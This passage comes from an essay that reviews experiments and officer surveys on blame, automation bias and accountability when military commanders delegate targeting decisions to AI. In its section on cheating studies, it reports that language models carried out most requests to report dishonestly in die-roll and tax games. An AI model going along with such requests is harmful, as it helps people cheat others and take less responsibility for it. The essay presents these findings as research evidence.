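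The researchers programmed the algorithm to be exactly as good as the people in the room, and showed participants how often it failed. Participants were therefore choosing between a human and an algorithm of equal ability.

When things went well, it made no difference whether a human or a machine had done the work. When they went badly, participants who had delegated to another human received as much punishment as if they had failed themselves, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received less. Feier and colleagues had suggested beforehand that people might see a machine's failure as further outside the delegator's control than a human's. Participants did not seem to expect this leniency, since they were not significantly more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

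This experiment is the most direct evidence of blame shifting, because the people deciding on the punishment had lost money themselves and could take it out of somebody's pay. It contradicts Kneer and Christen, whose participants held the general more responsible when he sent an AI instead of a human. The difference in stakes may explain this. A failed puzzle costs a few euros, so participants have little reason to think that delegating it is reckless. Sending a machine armed with bombs is a more serious decision, and onlookers may judge the choice itself.

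The two studies also differ in how the human fails. Kneer and Christen's human pilot deliberately commits an atrocity, which gives people a strong reason to blame him instead of the general. Feier and colleagues' human helper only gets some puzzles wrong. Delegating to a human may therefore spare a commander much of the blame if that person commits a crime, but little of it if they make an honest mistake.

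### What the officer would otherwise have done

Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are arranged by the officer's alternative to using the machine:

| The alternative | Effect of the machine on the human's blame | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the act personally | Lower | Zwald and colleagues; McManus and colleagues |
| Sending a human who commits a deliberate crime | Higher | Kneer and Christen |
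| Sending a human who makes an honest mistake | Lower | Feier and colleagues, in a game with small stakes |
| Using a less sophisticated machine | About the same | Dawtry and Callan |

These experiments suggest that delegating lowers *b* for a drone operator or junior officer who would otherwise choose the target personally. Senior commanders seldom do the killing themselves, so their usual alternative to a machine is a human crew, and the evidence on that comparison is limited and mixed. The argument from self-interest might therefore hold for a general but not for a lieutenant. This is a problem for the argument because the lieutenant may be the one with ninety seconds to decide.

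When a person and a machine share a task, how observers divide the blame depends a lot on which of them seems to have broken a rule. If the machine malfunctions in approved conditions, observers can blame it as well as the officer. If the officer ignored a warning, blame shifts back to the officer, who has then also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the human more than the machine when both had failed.

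Foreseeability matters for the same reason. When Carro and Lagnado asked people to explain their ratings in the first study, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or whether someone could have foreseen the harm, another 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned the violation of a norm. McManus and colleagues' participants also blamed soldiers less when the soldiers did not know about the programming that led to the harm. As in a war-crimes trial, the lower blame for ignorance gives an officer a reason not to read the test report. Onlookers might be less forgiving if they learned that the officer had avoided reading it, but none of these experiments tested this.

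The choice to delegate can also be wrong in itself. Observers seem to blame Kneer and Christen's general for delegating, but they do not blame Feier and colleagues' puzzle-solvers for it. Both results would make sense if people judge whether the choice was reasonable, but this is a guess. Testing it would require a story in which a commander sends either a well-tested machine or a badly tested one, with a human crew as the comparison.

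### Who does the judging

None of these experiments includes a commander who spends only a few seconds approving each AI-proposed target, although officers reportedly used Lavender this way. Recent surveys about military AI often don't measure whom people would blame when a weapon kills the wrong person. For example, Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which warnings about targeting risks had similar effects on public support for these weapons in each country.

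Most participants are internet users who earn a small fee for reading a paragraph; Carro and Lagnado paid between £0.75 and £0.90. The paragraph tells them who did what, which an investigator may need months to find out, as after Minab. Participants don't read a case file, hear the officer's side or discuss the case with anybody.

The observers in these experiments are a reasonable stand-in for the public, and public anger can affect an officer's career through politicians and the press, as it probably did after the World Central Kitchen strike. But an admiral deciding whether to keep a captain considers whether the captain can still be trusted with a ship, rather than how much blame the captain deserves. The admiral might think the captain only slightly to blame for an AI's mistake and still remove the captain for failing to notice it.

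A promotion board has even less in common with these participants. Its members compare officers with one another, so a small doubt about one candidate may be enough for them to prefer another. A judge must apply a legal test and may have to ignore the feeling that somebody ought to be punished. Researchers would learn more about *b* from an experiment like the one Tacconelli and colleagues ran with German doctors, but with serving colonels and admirals, than from another thousand people recruited online.

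## Behaviour experiments and officer surveys: what people do when blame can be shared

If observers are lenient about a machine's mistakes, a self-interested officer has a reason to delegate, but will act on it only if they expect that leniency. The puzzle-solvers in Feier and colleagues' study apparently didn't expect it. To find out who will delegate, researchers have to watch people choose or, if they can't, ask officers.

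### Cheating with a dial

Some of the clearest evidence on how people behave when they delegate to AI comes from experiments on petty cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report ten die rolls, at one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average and ten sixes earn 60, so someone who reports all sixes gains about 25 cents on average by cheating.

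In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to tell a machine how to report them:

| Method | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number the die could show | About 75% |
| Choosing one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

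To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, the participant only has to ask for profit, and the machine produces the false report. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating morally easier because people never have to spell out what they want. The dial had seven settings, and presumably a participant who moved it one notch away from accuracy counted as partly dishonest, so the 15% figure would overstate the dishonesty. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead.

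A targeting program could offer a commander a similar dial. A commander who would never write "attack even if there is a one in three chance that it is a school" might still turn the dial from "caution" towards "tempo".

The vague methods changed what people asked the machine to do, but did not make them more likely to delegate. In a second study, 801 people could choose between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when offered the example sets or the dial, but about half delegated whichever method was offered. In later studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, although their careers were not at stake. Some officers may also keep decisions simply because they prefer to make them.

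The later studies compared machine and human helpers, giving both written instructions. In the die-roll task, participants did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than humans. In a tax game, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%. The helpers' obedience differed much more. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game, but these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, a commander who gives a person a questionable order has some chance of hearing an objection.

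*AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports that the whole project included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, so chance is unlikely to explain the main results. It is less clear whether they apply to officers. Participants who cheated avoided an uncomfortable thought about themselves, whereas the argument about commanders concerns what a superior might do to them. A superior could read the dial setting in a log, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

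*Hiding Behind Machines* and the second die-roll study suggest that people don't seek out a machine in order to share the blame. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* suggests that they do. Its participants decided how much money to give to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave less, and those who held it more responsible were more likely to involve it. This is a correlation, so some of them may have held the AI responsible because they had used it.

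### Feeling less responsible

Peter Asaro claimed, without data, that commanders feel less responsible for what sophisticated systems do. Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have since collected data on this. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 31 cadets to play drone operators looking at a radar grid. If an enemy appeared and the cadet held fire, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy but could also kill allies nearby.

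The cadets had three levels of help. At the lowest level, the system marked the area of danger around the enemy. At the next, it also displayed the risk to allies on a coloured scale. At the highest, it marked the area and recommended whether to attack, based on the expected number of dead allies. For example, if 20 allies each had a 40% chance of dying, attacking would kill eight of them on average, so the system recommended holding fire, in which case five would die. The researchers did not tell the cadets how the system reached its recommendations.

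After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with the marked area to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not statistically significant. Help from the system did not significantly change how often they attacked, but they chose the option with fewer expected deaths more often with the recommendation (95.8%) than with the risk scale (92.6%).

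The experiment also used a less direct measure, called intentional binding. People tend to feel that less time passes between an action and its effect when they have acted voluntarily, so psychologists use the perceived delay to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own actions. The cadets estimated the delay between confirming their decision and hearing a tone, and their estimates did not depend on how much help they had. They may have felt just as much in control when they had more help, but thought that the system deserved some of the responsibility.

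*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) added civilians, infrastructure and a deadline. Its 36 participants, all cadets or officers, had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to launch a drone attack. Felt responsibility averaged 75 without AI advice and 69 with it, and 73 with the longer deadline and 71 with the shorter one. These differences are small on a scale 200 points wide. The researchers reported no effect of either the advice or the deadline on how often participants attacked, although they had expected participants to rely more on the AI under time pressure.

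A civilian study found a larger effect. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision, and their rating of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI's role grew. But the stories also specified how much authority the human had, so the study's design partly produced the result.

Asaro may therefore be right about the direction of the effect, at least when a system gives advice. A six-point drop would be a mild case of Filler's "moral car wash". But an officer can feel little guilt about a machine's mistake and still fear how a superior will respond to it. The Belgian experiments measured only how responsible participants felt, and none of them faced an investigation.

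Operators can also feel too responsible. Devitt (2022) warns that militaries may nudge operators into complying with an algorithm and then punish them for the result. Some may become detached, and others may feel responsible for harm they could not have prevented. She proposes adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers already use to study difficult decisions. Asking these questions after real operations could show whether a drop like the Belgian one occurs outside the laboratory.

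### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. Staff at Central Command may have made an error of omission before the Minab strike if they expected Maven to flag old records. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

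Automation bias is a problem for the argument from self-interest because it involves no decision to delegate. An officer who simply believes what the screen shows may give up control without noticing, and therefore without worrying about their career.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They then usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

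Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with knowledge and experience. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. An officer who has had a short course on a targeting program might therefore rely on it more than one who has had no training.

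The top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. The survey was also done in 2022, before chatbots became everyday tools, so people with moderate experience today may behave differently.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, and an "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than an untested one. Participants did not know this. The experiment shows how much advice and a reassuring description can influence people, but a high rate of switching doesn't by itself prove bias.

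Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. The share of changed answers was 14% for the cadets and 23% for the comparison group in the paper's summary statistics, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. On either pair of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little under two-thirds as often as the comparison group.

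Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have taught the cadets to calibrate their trust. That is possible, but the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who do well in practice usually change their answers less. Skill at identifying aircraft would not help an officer who has to judge a list of suspected militants.

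The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Official certification might similarly make officers more willing to delegate because they believe the system works, apart from any protection it offers in an investigation.

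Time pressure makes a machine's errors harder to catch. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions, and noticed fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The longer limit is more time than some accounts of wartime targeting describe, including the reported 20 seconds per Lavender target, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender were probably wrong.

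Seeing the target directly may help soldiers keep their moral self-restraint when they use AI. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* discusses a worry that such systems could weaken that restraint by opening a responsibility gap. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra asked participants in simulated battles whether to shoot, with or without an AI that helped them identify what they saw. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the AI made no significant difference in fairly simple situations where people trusted their own senses. An officer approving a target from a database usually has no comparable view of it.

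### What officers trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology (*AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko 2026). Each officer rated nine versions of this scenario for trust. Nine features varied randomly and independently across the versions, including whether the AI was lethal, how precise it was, how many civilians died, and who regulated it. This let Lushenko estimate how much each feature changed the officers' trust.

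The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was highly precise, when people kept some control over it, and when it was subject to international regulation. They also considered the danger to civilians and friendly troops and how much the AI contributed to the mission. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier article on the research, Lushenko (2024) described service members as doubtful overall about working with AI in a war against a near-equal opponent.

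Self-interest would explain the officers' preference for human control, but so would doubts about the machine or a belief that people should decide who dies. Lushenko also mentions earlier research in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. Concern for the troops would explain that preference at least as well as concern for a career.

The result on regulation is more suggestive. The officers may have been more willing to trust a machine under broad oversight because someone else would share the blame. Before presenting his findings, Lushenko notes that such oversight may help to "diffuse accountability" for unintended harm, especially civilian deaths. But the officers may instead have expected a regulated weapon to be safer, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

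Lushenko also cites a 2025 survey of senior British officers, which found that their attitudes depended on broadly similar considerations. Earlier surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers are less useful here because they cannot establish which feature of a weapon changed soldiers' minds about AI. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko calls these surveys more descriptive than experimental and says they do not specifically address trust.

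The West Point survey compares cadets with civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about seven percentage points, while the public agreed on balance by about 27 points. The cadets were also more worried about AI's dangers, but a larger share of them found it exciting and saw useful applications for it. An officer with these views might support buying a targeting system and still check everything it recommended.

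The central claim of the argument from self-interest is that fear for their careers affects how much officers would delegate. None of these studies included a question to officers about this, and no published survey appears to have included one. Lushenko writes that leaders who followed an AI's recommendations could lose their office or command if they were blamed for a failed war, but personal consequences were not among the nine features he varied.

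David Studdert and colleagues put a very similar question to 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and reported in 2005 that 93% practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests. Doctors who wanted legal protection had some reason to exaggerate, but officers would have a reason to understate the effect, because few would want to admit that the next promotion influenced a decision to kill. A survey like Lushenko's could get around this by adding a tenth feature, such as whether the commander or the program's managers would answer for a mistake. Researchers could then measure the effect of personal accountability without asking officers to admit to it.

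### When people know they will have to explain

Psychologists can create a mild form of accountability by telling participants in advance that they will have to justify what they do. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tried this in 2000 with a simulated flying task and a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice or missed something. Participants who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, followed the wrong advice less often and caught more of what the computer missed. This supports part of the argument about commanders, since people who expect to explain themselves seem to rely less blindly on a machine.

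In a 1998 simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. If AI advice reduces felt responsibility, as in the Belgian experiments, it might also make people less likely to check the advice. Nobody has tested those two steps together, and the pilot result may only show that conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

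The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before they decide, and when they will face a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. People who know what the audience wants tend to go along with it, and those who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. An officer usually has a fair idea of what the admiral wants. The safe course is to keep the decision if the admiral distrusts AI, but it may be to accept the system's recommendation if the admiral has spent two years promoting Maven.

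People also decide differently depending on whether they expect to be judged on how they decided or on how things turned out. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people put less money into a failing course of action when they expected someone to evaluate their reasoning instead of the result. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that accountability for the process improved some aspects of judgement, while accountability for the outcome did not. A person who can do everything right and still suffer for a bad result has an incentive to choose whatever will be easiest to defend. That could mean holding fire, asking a superior to decide, or following the software.

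Officers face a mixture of process and outcome accountability. Naval superiors say they remove captains for ignoring procedures, while Junge complains that the Navy punishes outcomes. Moving towards process would probably help only if the process required independent thought. An officer can satisfy a checklist item such as "review system recommendation" by reading the screen and clicking. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs against automation bias actively encourage people to verify the output, whereas simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A checklist could instead require the officer to record what the building is and which source, other than the program, confirms it. The officer would have to find this out before deciding, and could explain it later.

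### From the laboratory to a war

Most of these participants had almost nothing to lose. Those who cheated in the die-roll task gained about 25 cents, and West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of a course for completing the survey, whether or not they shot down their own side in the scenario. The cadets have also never commanded a unit. *Robots in the moral loop* adds that most research on how machines influence moral choices has relied on short encounters and dilemmas with only two options. Real commanders have more options, such as asking for another drone pass, waiting an hour or choosing a smaller bomb.

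Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose, which suggests that officers in combat would delegate less than people in a laboratory. But combat also brings time pressure, which makes a machine's errors harder to notice. It is therefore unknown whether people rely on machines more or less in combat than in an experiment, which makes the difference hard to allow for.

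Stated attitudes may also fail to predict what officers do. An officer who tells a researcher that humans should stay in control may later join a headquarters where everyone uses Maven and the commander wants 300 targets by morning. Lushenko acknowledges that officers may have no choice about whether to adopt AI, although senior ones can influence how their organisations adopt it. The surveys are better evidence of what officers would resist or ask for when they have a say.

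An experiment could test the central claim much more directly by using an exercise that affects promotion, perhaps the new evaluation for officers seeking their first star. Before the exercise, the organisers could tell some candidates that a board would examine how they had verified each target, tell others that it would look only at the results, and tell the rest nothing about a review. The targeting software would give everyone the same mix of good and bad recommendations. If candidates who expected a review kept more decisions for themselves, or rejected more of the bad recommendations, the armed forces would have direct evidence that accountability changes how much officers delegate. The candidates would have to believe that the board's opinion counted, which may be why no one has run such an experiment.
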